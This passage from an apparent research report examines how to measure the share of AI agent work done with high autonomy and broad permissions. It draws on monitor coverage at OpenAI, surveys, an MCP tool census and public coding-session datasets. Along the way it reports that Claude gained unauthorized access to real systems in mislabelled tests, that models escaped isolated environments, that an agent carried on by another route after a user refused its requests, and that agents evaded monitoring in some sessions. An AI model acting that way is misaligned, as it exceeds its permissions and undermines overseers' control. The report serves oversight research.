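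A session that a model monitors after the fact can still belong to the high-autonomy, high-permission context, because such monitoring does not ensure timely human review. OpenAI said that it sends more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. That may be quick enough to investigate an incident, but an agent can complete many actions in that time.

### What the denominator includes

OpenAI's 0.1% figure is a share of internal coding traffic. "Traffic" could mean trajectories, requests or the amount of text processed, and each would give a different percentage. Because the figure is limited to "coding", it could also exclude agents that run experiments, search internal documents or handle office work.

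*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later three-week examination at OpenAI, in July and August, by an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. One of their main aims was to estimate what fraction of agentic inference (the computation that runs agents) OpenAI monitored. METR's estimate was roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

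That would leave 6% to 25% unmonitored, at least 60 times the maximum OpenAI gave in March. Both figures could still be correct. If coding made up 80% of agentic traffic, and OpenAI monitored 99.9% of the coding and none of the rest, it would be monitoring about 80% of agentic traffic overall. The figures also apply to different dates. METR's estimate is for July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding the system, so current coverage may be higher.

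The difference matters a great deal for a context share. If a fraction c of traffic is monitored and a context makes up a share s of the monitored part, then

c × s ≤ overall share ≤ c × s + (1 − c)

The lower limit applies if none of the unmonitored traffic belongs to the context, and the upper limit applies if all of it does. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which 10% of monitored traffic is high-autonomy and high-permission.

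| Coverage | Lowest possible overall share | Highest possible overall share |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9.99% | 10.09% |
| 94% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 32.5% |

At 99.9% coverage, the unseen traffic hardly affects the share of a context this common, but it could double the share of one that makes up only 0.1% of monitored traffic. Custom and local setups also seem more likely than standard ones to have unusual permissions, so the unseen traffic may not resemble the rest.

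### How to estimate an unseen fraction

A monitor's records cannot show how much it misses, so the company needs a second count that does not depend on the monitor. The most obvious source is the servers that run its models. Every request uses computing power there, so the serving system can count requests that the monitor never reads. Dividing monitored requests by all internal requests gives the monitor's coverage. This works only if the company can separate agents from other uses, and it misses any model that staff run on hardware outside the main serving system.

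Another method estimates the monitor's coverage from an independent sample, without needing the total number of sessions. Suppose security software on employees' computers detects 5,000 agent sessions in a week, and 4,500 of them also appear in the monitor's records. Coverage is about 90%. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The coverage estimate will be too high if both systems tend to miss the same sessions. For example, both may miss agents on a researcher's experimental server.

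According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that in one comparison of this kind, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it cannot show that the gap is as small as 0.1%. When n independent checks find no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. Thirty reports would rule out a miss rate above about 10%, and it would take about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. Employees are also most likely to notice problems in the tools they use every day, and the monitor is most likely to cover those tools.

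Rein and Kaufman used a third approach. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitor configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Interviews and code can reveal a route to the models that no log records, although estimating how much traffic takes that route may require judgment. METR's range of 75% to 94% is wide, which suggests that coverage is hard to estimate precisely even with this much access.

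### When the label for a context is wrong

Even with complete records, a developer will get the context share wrong if it misunderstands the conditions its agents work under, as happened in several of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs in July found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew.

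That review had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff found another set of runs with internet access while gathering material for METR. The set included another incident, from January, about six months before Anthropic noticed the problem. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as serious.

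These agents could reach the whole internet, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped expose the problem sooner. The runs therefore belonged to the high-autonomy, high-permission context, even though the developer's label put them near the opposite extreme, since an agent in a closed test is supposed to have no permissions that matter outside the test.

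A classifier that read the transcripts could easily have repeated the mistake, because the instructions said there was no internet access. A permissions scale based on the company's own assets would also have failed, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, and the organizations at risk were outside the company.

The incident rate also depends heavily on how runs are labeled. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 24,000, while seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Both denominators probably include many runs without an open connection, so neither figure is the rate for tests that had one. Calculating that rate would require counting every run with an open connection, including those in which nothing went wrong. Searching transcripts for web addresses would undercount these runs, because an agent may never use its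 access.

A small labeling error can greatly change the count, because developers run so many tests. Suppose a company has 100,000 internal work sessions, of which 1,000 are high-autonomy and high-permission. It also runs a million tests that it labels as closed. If 0.1% of those labels are wrong, the tests add 1,000 sessions to the count and double it.

Checking the environment before a run would correct only some labels. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, so the environment's label became wrong during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different case, a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude internet access and Claude took unauthorized actions online. Claude misbehaved,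 but the environment was labeled correctly because the testers knew about the connection.

A developer could reduce these errors by recording what an agent can reach. Each test environment could try to contact an outside address at the start of a run and at regular intervals, then store the result beside the label. Network logs would also record any connections the agent made. For older runs without such records, the developer could report how many it never verified as isolated and calculate the context share with and without them.

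## Surveys of organizations and practitioners

A developer's logs cover only its own products. An organization may run agents from three developers, let several of them share one account, check their output in a weekly meeting and leave an abandoned agent connected to its customer database. No single developer can observe all of this, but people inside the organization may know it. Surveys can also cover written approval policies and credentials that never appear in a conversation. However, most surveys measure how many organizations follow a practice at all, while the weighting formula requires the share of agents' work done that way.

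### Two widely reported surveys

News coverage in October 2026 reported that 70% of organizations let AI agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, says the figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, attributes the figures to Illumio, a security company whose products limit which systems on a network can connect to each other.

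The 70% result is narrower than the headline, and is closer to a measure of change than of how much AI does alone. Zorz reports that respondents said AI now decides or does things on its own that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. An organization qualifies if it has stopped checking how AI sorts its support tickets, even if people still approve everything else. An organization that let its AI act without approval two years ago could truthfully answer no, because nothing has changed since.

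Illumio's more specific questions produced lower figures: 32% were comfortable letting AI run security investigations without human review, 29% with unsupervised code deployment, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access. These figures measure comfort rather than practice. The reported result on practice covers only the 56% of respondents who were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Of this group, 47% permit autonomous AI actions in live systems. The share of all respondents who do so is therefore between 26%, if none of the others permit such actions, and 70%, if all of them do.

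The 49% figure is mainly a reason to be cautious about surveys. If half of organizations cannot audit every action, many respondents would have to guess what share of actions a person approves. The figure does not measure supervision, because an organization can keep a complete record of actions that nobody reviewed.

The other widely quoted result comes from *Agents Without Guardrails*, a report by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that EMA compiled the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the 202 respondents were IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin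 of error of about 7 percentage points.

The 65% combines the roughly 29% of respondents who reported a measurable effect on the organization and the roughly 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught first. TechInformed gives the wording as acting outside the agent's "intended scope or authorized access", which could cover both an agent that edits one extra file and one that reads the payroll. Just over a third of respondents knew of no such case.

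### How wording changes the answer

Figures from other surveys on autonomy start at 13%. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes security practices, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. The security company Darktrace asked specifically about security operations. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports results from JumpCloud, which sells identity and device management. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers.

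| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Their agents are fully autonomous | 13% |
| Darktrace | AI can act independently in security operations | 14% |
| JumpCloud, reported by Krishna | Agents may take high-risk actions with no human involved | 26% |
| Survey reported by Pogorelec | Their AI can act on its own | Over half |
| Illumio, reported by Lagonsin | AI takes actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% |

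The surveys reached different people, but differences in question wording probably explain much of the variation in their results. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 13% of organizations gave agents full autonomy, and another 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but had people review higher-risk actions. Together, 66% allowed some unsupervised action, which is close to Illumio's 70%. Many of the organizations in Illumio's figure may therefore still have people review higher-risk actions.

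Headlines can also change the meaning of a survey result. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. In The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), the headline is that 77% require approval. A company can hesitate to let AI act alone without having a rule against it. Both versions are compatible with Illumio's finding, because a company can require approval for some actions and have dropped the requirement for others. If 77% of a group did the first and 70% of the same group did the second, at least 47% would have done both.

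The professional association ISACA (2026) used more informative answer options in a poll of more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, security and related fields. It found that:

- 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution
- 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterward
- 11% said humans intervene only when alerted to a possible problem
- 20% did not know

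The word "most" allows a rough estimate of the share of actions that people approve in advance. The estimate assumes that each respondent stands for one organization, that all the organizations are equally active, and that those that chose another description approve no more than half of actions in advance. The share is then at least 18%, because the 36% approve more than half of their actions. It is at most 78%, if the 36% and the "don't know" group approve everything and the rest approve half. This range is very wide, but most of the other surveys do not allow even a rough estimate.

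Questions about incidents usually ask whether something has happened at least once, so the share answering yes tends to rise toward 100% as organizations use agents more, even if each session becomes safer. In Illumio's survey, 76% had seen at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign, but only 24% said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorized action. Economist Enterprise (2026), in a study supported by the data security company Rubrik, found that 98% had experienced a disruptive agent-related incident. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix found what it called insider risk from agents at 95% of companies.

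### Credentials and forgotten agents

Survey questions about permissions can also blur the difference between what organizations ever do and what they usually do. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) presents a Cloud Security Alliance survey with a question on how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. 43% of respondents chose a shared or generic service account, 36% an identity dedicated to the agent and 31% a human user's identity. The answers add up to well over 100% because an organization can use several arrangements. An agent that uses a shared account or a human user's account has all of that account's permissions, whether or not it needs them.

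In EMA's survey, only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials. EMA seems to have asked for one description of the organization's overall policy, which would help explain the difference. Over half required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, and 32% required one but didn't enforce it consistently. An organization with inconsistent enforcement could have hundreds of agents on shared accounts and still not count toward the 3%.

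Two other surveys fall between these results. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 9% of 327 decision-makers in the US and UK let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of nearly 9,000 people by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs. Three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other program. None of the four results measures the share of agents or sessions that run on borrowed credentials.

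Borrowed identities also make it harder for an organization to count its own agents' work. In Baron's survey, 68% of respondents could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Some organizations do not know which agents they have. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they had not known about, and in EMA's survey, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents.

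The Cloud Security Alliance contrasts the 82% with the 68% who were confident that they could see their agents. At least half of respondents must belong to both groups, but their two answers don't necessarily conflict. A company that searches carefully will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, and may be confident because it searched.

Forgotten agents can distort a count in the other direction. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings from the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems instead of using a survey. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, though some may have been on quarterly schedules. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of these dormant agents, which is a security risk, but an agent that does not run adds no sessions to a context share.

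Suppose a company has 100 agents, of which 76 are dormant and have broad permissions. If six of the 24 active agents also have broad permissions, the company can accurately report that 82% of its agents have them, although only 25% of its active agents do.

### Who pays and who answers

Most of the sponsors sell products meant to address the problems their surveys report. Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey and helped write the questions, although the nonprofit's analysts interpreted the results. Aembit, which sponsored Baron's report, sells access management for agents.

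Many vendor reports also describe companies as confident but unprepared. Illumio's *Global Study Exposes Critical Gap Between Cyberattack Detection and Containment* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which 95% were confident they could detect attacks, but nearly half struggled to stop them. EMA found that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% gave agents the least access they needed. At least 61% must therefore have been confident without following that practice. The gap is real, but its size depends partly on comparing a loose measure of confidence ("at least somewhat confident") with a strict measure of practice.

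A survey can be accurate even when its sponsor has an interest in the results. ISACA does not depend on selling security software, and its poll also suggests that prior approval of most actions is far from universal. It does sell AI courses and credentials, though, and its announcement promotes them beside the results. Sponsors probably have the most influence over which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, so detailed breakdowns are more trustworthy than a single alarming percentage.

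Respondents may also disagree about what an agent is. Illumio's 70% figure is about "AI", which could include a spam filter that deletes messages. In Baron's survey, 63% agreed that different teams describe agents inconsistently. The Cloud Security Alliance saw signs of the same confusion in a survey with the identity company Strata, where 58% estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. Even with a clear definition, that answer would help little with weighting, because the top of the range is 100 times the bottom.

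Many respondents lack the information to answer. A fifth of those in ISACA's poll did not know how people oversee AI decisions, and a third of Baron's respondents were unsure how often their agents' credentials change. Answers also vary by job title. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives said that AI had high autonomy in security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents. Postman's researchers warn that executives' views may not match what their teams do day to day.

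Survey results can also date quickly. JumpCloud reports that in six months, the share of organizations requiring a person to review high-risk actions in advance fell from 40% to 25%, while the share allowing full autonomy for such actions rose from 11% to 26%. Changes in who responded could explain some of the difference, and surveying the same organizations twice would measure the trend better.

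### Official business surveys

The U.S. Census Bureau, which does not sell security products, runs a nationally representative survey of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at between 17% and 20% of businesses from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The claim that 70% of organizations let AI act alone therefore describes the organizations whose IT and security staff answered Illumio's survey. It cannot apply to businesses in general, because most did not report using AI.

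The bureau's figures also depend on how its questions are worded. In November 2025, the bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A law firm that used AI only for its own accounts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

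The U.S. Census Bureau has also added a set of AI questions to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*. According to its filing, they cover how businesses use AI, including generative AI, across a broad range of functions. The headline results do not separate agents from other AI or show who approves an agent's actions. Adding a few questions on agents would be one of the cheapest ways to get representative figures.

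Official data show how much weighting matters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. But employment is a poor proxy for agent activity, since a firm of 20 people may run more agents than a retailer with 20,000.

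### People who build agents

Surveys of practitioners ask people about systems they work on, which they should know better than an executive removed from the work would. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They recruited survey respondents between July and October 2025 through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks. Their main results cover the 86 systems that were in production or a pilot.

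Most of these systems seemed simple and closely supervised. Of the 60 with responses on this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with a predefined structure. Only one let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

The question was "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required?" User input is different from human review. An assistant may finish a task in four steps and then need the user's next request, though nobody checks the four steps. The questionnaire also allowed the "user" to be another program, although about 93% of the deployed systems served people. The number of steps does not indicate what the system can do in each step.

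Each system also counts once, regardless of how much work it does. About 43% of the systems served hundreds of users, while 26% served tens of thousands to more than a million a day. The 68% corresponds to about 41 systems, leaving 19 that could run longer. If the 41 each handled 500 tasks a day and the 19 each handled 50, the longer-running systems would account for 4% of tasks. If the volumes were reversed, they would account for 82%. Pan and colleagues asked how many tasks each system handled per day, so they could publish a weighted result if enough people answered.

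Pan and colleagues warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their sample overrepresents people in their networks, and even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The study is better evidence of why builders limit autonomy. Teams said they kept workflows short because agents were unreliable, and some restricted agents to read-only access or had engineers approve each recommended action. As agents become more reliable, teams will have less reason to limit them, so the 2025 results may understate autonomy in late 2026.

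### People who use coding agents

A year later, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use agents to write software. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then based a survey on the interviews. Of 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited respondents through industry contacts, social media and online communities, and over half worked in Sweden or Brazil.

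Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. For overseeing agents, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect them, 52.3% said they check the result at the end and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. These answers overlap because one person can watch an agent closely on a customer's system and ignore it on a hobby project. The 40.2% is therefore the share of people who sometimes let agents run with little monitoring, and the share of their sessions run this way could be much smaller. The similar figure in METR's survey, for unrestricted commands on low-stakes work, has the same limitation.

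The interviews explain why one person's supervision varies. Participants paid more attention to risky or unexpected requests, and less when requests became familiar, the agent was in an isolated environment or a deadline was close. One participant, who had three hours to deliver some code, described shipping it unread after a test worked. After another refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by some other route. Averaging across a person's sessions would hide the few with almost no supervision.

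People probably also overestimate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 22% of respondents claimed to pay close attention but did not say they read the requests carefully. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, only 13.6% of testers refused. Recorded permission settings are a better source for how often people skip approval, while surveys are better for learning why they skip it and whether they review the work later.

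56.1% of respondents said they would never grant an agent root access (full control of the computer), and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. These answers describe intentions, which may differ from the access agents actually have. For example, an agent on a developer's laptop may be able to read a password file without asking. The other 43.9% have not necessarily granted root access.

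The users in this study seem to supervise agents less than the builders in Pan and colleagues' study do. Differences in the studies' dates and in the type of agent may each explain part of this. A company that builds an insurance agent for its staff can fix the order of steps in advance, while a programmer with a general-purpose coding agent chooses how much freedom to give it each time. An average across the two samples would not accurately describe either group.

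### From organizations to activity

Converting a share of organizations into a share of activity takes two more numbers: how much of its agents' work each organization leaves unsupervised, and how much work its agents do in total. If organization i accounts for a fraction wᵢ of all agent actions and leaves a fraction uᵢ of its own actions unsupervised, then

unsupervised share of all actions = Σ (wᵢ × uᵢ)

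A survey that reports only the share of organizations allowing unsupervised action cannot show the share of actions for which it is allowed. If 70 of 100 equally active organizations each allow it for 1% of actions, and the rest never do, it is allowed for 0.7% of all actions. If the 70 each allow it for 90%, it is allowed for 63%.

The range is wider if some organizations are more active than others. The table shows the total if each of the 70 organizations is as active as each of the other 30, ten times as active, or a tenth as active.

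| Unsupervised share within each of the 70 | Equally active | Ten times as active | A tenth as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7% | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 35% | 48% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 63% | 86% | 17% |

Organizations that give agents broader permissions probably also use agents more. In Postman's survey, companies that design their APIs before the surrounding software run many more agents than others, and 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not design APIs first at all. This correlation suggests that the middle columns are more realistic than the last one, but it does not show which row applies. The choice of row matters more, because moving from 1% to 90% changes the total by a factor of 90.

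All of these totals also leave out permissions. Multiplying them by another survey's figure for broad permissions would work only if autonomy and permissions were unrelated, but many organizations say they supervise high-risk actions more closely.

Incident surveys are just as hard to convert into conditional rates. If every organization runs N sessions, and each session independently has a probability p that someone notices an agent exceeding its scope, the share of organizations with at least one such case is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals EMA's 65% when N × p is about 1.05. The same survey result is therefore consistent with a rate of about 1 in 950 sessions if each organization runs 1,000, and about 1 in 950,000 if each runs a million.

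### Questions that would yield a context share

A useful survey would ask for counts over a recent, fixed period and ask about autonomy and permissions together. The Cloud Security Alliance came fairly close when it asked organizations what proportion of their agents had a defined owner, and 15% answered between 76% and 100%. The same format would work for approval, but the question should be about the proportion of sessions, not agents, so that dormant agents do not count.

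Researchers should calculate the overall share of unsupervised sessions from the organizations' combined counts rather than by averaging their percentages. If one organization reports 10 unsupervised sessions out of 100 and another reports 9,000 out of 10,000, the average of their percentages is 50%, but 89% of all the sessions are unsupervised. Because a few heavy users can dominate the total, the sample should include as many of the largest users as possible and a random selection of the rest. Each answer should be weighted to account for the respondent's chance of being selected.

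The person who runs the agents should answer, with help from logs where they exist. The survey should define "agent" and "session" for respondents and tell them to include runs that a schedule or program starts. Six questions would then be enough:

1. How many agent sessions did your organization run last week, across all developers' products?
2. In how many could the agent do something serious or hard to undo, such as make a payment, delete records or change a live system, whether or not it did?
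3. In how many of the sessions in question 2 could the agent do this without a person reviewing the action in time to stop it?
4. In how many of the sessions in question 3 did an automated reviewer have the power to block actions?
5. How many of the sessions in question 3 used a shared account or an employee's credentials?
6. For each answer, did the number come from logs, from settings or from an estimate, and what are the lowest and highest values you consider plausible?

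## What outsiders can measure from public data

Researchers without access to private logs can still study what developers and users publish, including the tools that agents call, the settings files that control agents, the code that runs them, and some complete records of coding sessions. Outsiders can recheck this evidence, which is rarely possible with a developer's private telemetry. But people choose what to make public, and most public sources show only what an agent can reach or only how closely someone supervises it.

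### A census of public tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for linking models to outside services. A programmer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. A calendar server, for example, might have one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them. Of the 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 20 support MCP.

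Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Most came from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the rest from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Stein removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that a language model judged not to be working servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

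Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent.

| Type | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

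The model also labeled each server as narrow or general in purpose. A narrow server works with one service, such as a particular bank's interface, while a general one gives access to an open environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer.

To validate the labels, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels. Only six of them labeled whether a tool's purpose was narrow or general, and they agreed with the model on 72% of those labels. People also agreed with one another much less about purpose than about the type of tool, scoring 0.3 compared with 0.7 on a scale that corrects for chance. Findings about general-purpose tools are therefore less certain than findings about action tools.

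To estimate stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in a US Department of Labor database, which includes a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than expected for such high-stakes work.

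These ratings describe the occupation rather than the tool. Stein found that medical tools typically help with tasks such as image processing and do not authorize prescriptions, so the occupation's rating overstates their stakes. A rating can also understate the stakes, since a tool that deletes a company's database would get only the medium rating given to systems administrators.

### The rise of action tools

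Stein used downloads to estimate which tools are popular. NPM and PyPI, the standard sites for installing JavaScript and Python software, had monthly figures for 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%.

General-purpose tools for operating browsers and computers drove much of this growth. The general-purpose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved tools that could act. But software and IT servers accounted for 90% of all downloads, so the trend mostly reflects use by programmers. One popular server controls a browser through Playwright, which programmers often use to test their own websites, so an "action in an open environment" may be a button click on an unpublished page.

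The category of action tools is also broad. It includes editing a file, which is easy to undo, and sending cryptocurrency, which is not. The 65% figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls on its API are irreversible.

The top 13 servers account for 79% of NPM downloads, so misclassifying one of them could shift the trend noticeably. Stein also used October 2025 tool lists for servers created before that month. A server that could only read data in January 2025 and gained action tools in June would therefore count as an action server from the start. This would make the early action share too high and the measured rise too small.

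### The case of payments

As a demonstration for financial regulators, Stein tracked servers that let agents make payments. Their number grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The model rated each server's payment autonomy from 0 to 4. Servers that only show invoices or payment history get a 1, those that create a payment link a 2, those that pay through a company such as PayPal a 3, and those that send money directly a 4. Human labelers agreed with 83% of these ratings.

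Payment servers seem to have grown roughly in line with public tools overall. They increased about 34-fold, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period.

A top rating means that the server itself sends the money without asking anyone. The agent software that calls the server may still ask the user for approval first, as Anthropic's hosted agent service does by default for MCP tools.

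Stein recommends this kind of monitoring as an early scan, followed by interviews and requests for usage data. It can reveal new uses before large companies support them. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same connection into their chatbots. For a regulator, the number of payment servers is more useful for deciding whom to question than for estimating how many payments agents make.

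### From downloads to use

A download records an installation, and several things separate that from an agent using a tool.

Automated installations inflate download counts. A company that installs a server on a fresh virtual machine for each of 500 daily test runs could add 500 downloads a day, while a programmer who installs it once and uses it for a year adds one. The effect is harder to predict because some setups reuse a saved copy instead of downloading a new one.

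The download figures leave out the many uses that involve no public download, including companies' private tools, copies that organizations keep on their own systems, remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. These omissions probably matter most outside software development, where people are less likely to install tools from a command line.

An installed tool may also never run. Stein's calculation treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server with 30 tools and a calendar server with three are each downloaded 1,000 times, the browser server accounts for 91% of the estimated use, even when agents call the calendar far more often.

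Smithery's own usage counts provide a partial check. Software and IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads, so downloads seem to exaggerate the role of programming only slightly. This comparison covers only subject matter, so it does not test the rise in action tools.

Built-in tools are the most serious gap in the public data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counted nearly 2 million tool calls by coding agents in real coding sessions. Only 1.4% went to MCP tools that users had installed, while over 45% were shell commands, which agents can run without MCP. Commands that contact other machines directly, such as those for remote login and file transfer, made up 1.6% on their own.

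If the action share of MCP calls in these sessions had risen by 38 percentage points, as it did for downloads, the action share of all calls would have changed by only about half a point. MCP probably matters more for office agents and chatbots, which often have no shell. But programmers account for most of the downloads, and a census of MCP tools leaves out nearly all of what their agents do.

Even a perfect record of tool use would not show how people supervise it. If one programmer approves every click and another runs the same browser tool overnight in bypass mode, their download records are identical.

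### Public coding sessions

The SWE-chat dataset comes much closer to observing behavior. Its sessions come from programmers who work in public repositories (shared project folders) and have installed Entire, a free program that saves a transcript of each coding session alongside the code. By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, including users' prompts and the agents' replies and tool calls.

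Outsiders can use the SWE-chat sessions to check Anthropic's telemetry. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat, compared with 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, compared with roughly 45. In both sources, most turns were short and a few were very long.

Anthropic reported that on complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. In SWE-chat, users interrupted more often (4.5% of turns) than Claude asked for clarification (about 3%). Differences in the tasks or in what counts as a question could explain the discrepancy.

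Users also corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts. This suggests that many people check results, but these checks come after the agent has acted. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept. That share more than doubled in eight months, from under 20% to over 50%. It measures how much code the agent wrote, not its autonomy, since a user can dictate every detail of that code.

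SWE-chat's most useful feature for estimating risk is that researchers can measure behavior and context in the same sessions. Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce, another group, found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. A researcher could sort all the sessions by the commands the agent ran and calculate the evasion rate for each category, without converting between units.

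The sample is unusual in several ways, however. Everyone in it chose to publish their sessions, so it is unlikely to include work on private systems such as a bank's. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The researchers also removed data that seemed to come from bots, which probably excludes much non-interactive use. If a user abandons everything the agent did, the transcript never reaches the public repository, so some of the worst sessions may be missing.

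The sample also changes as it grows. Between the April and September releases, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agents' code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. Part of that rise could come from new contributors rather than better agents.

A second collection helps show which findings depend on the sample. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves coding chats as text files. The two sets share no repositories. SWE-chat consists of command-line sessions, while only about 17% of the SpecStory sessions come from command-line agents. If a context were equally common in both sets, its frequency would be less likely to result from which sessions one tool records, although private companies would still be missing.

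### Traffic across many models

Developers cannot see how people use their rivals' models, and they cannot see most use of their own models whose weights they release. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to more than 300 models through one interface, can observe some of both kinds of use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. Models with public weights accounted for about a third of the tokens by late 2025.

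The researchers had a record of each request that showed the model, the number of tokens and whether the request used tool calling, but they never saw any prompts or replies. According to Stein's summary of the study, tool calling's share of tokens rose to about 15% by late 2025.

Counting by token gives agents a lot of weight, because an agent typically resends the whole conversation at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the run uses 210,000 tokens, while 20 separate 1,000-token questions use 20,000. Agents' share of requests could therefore be well below 15%.

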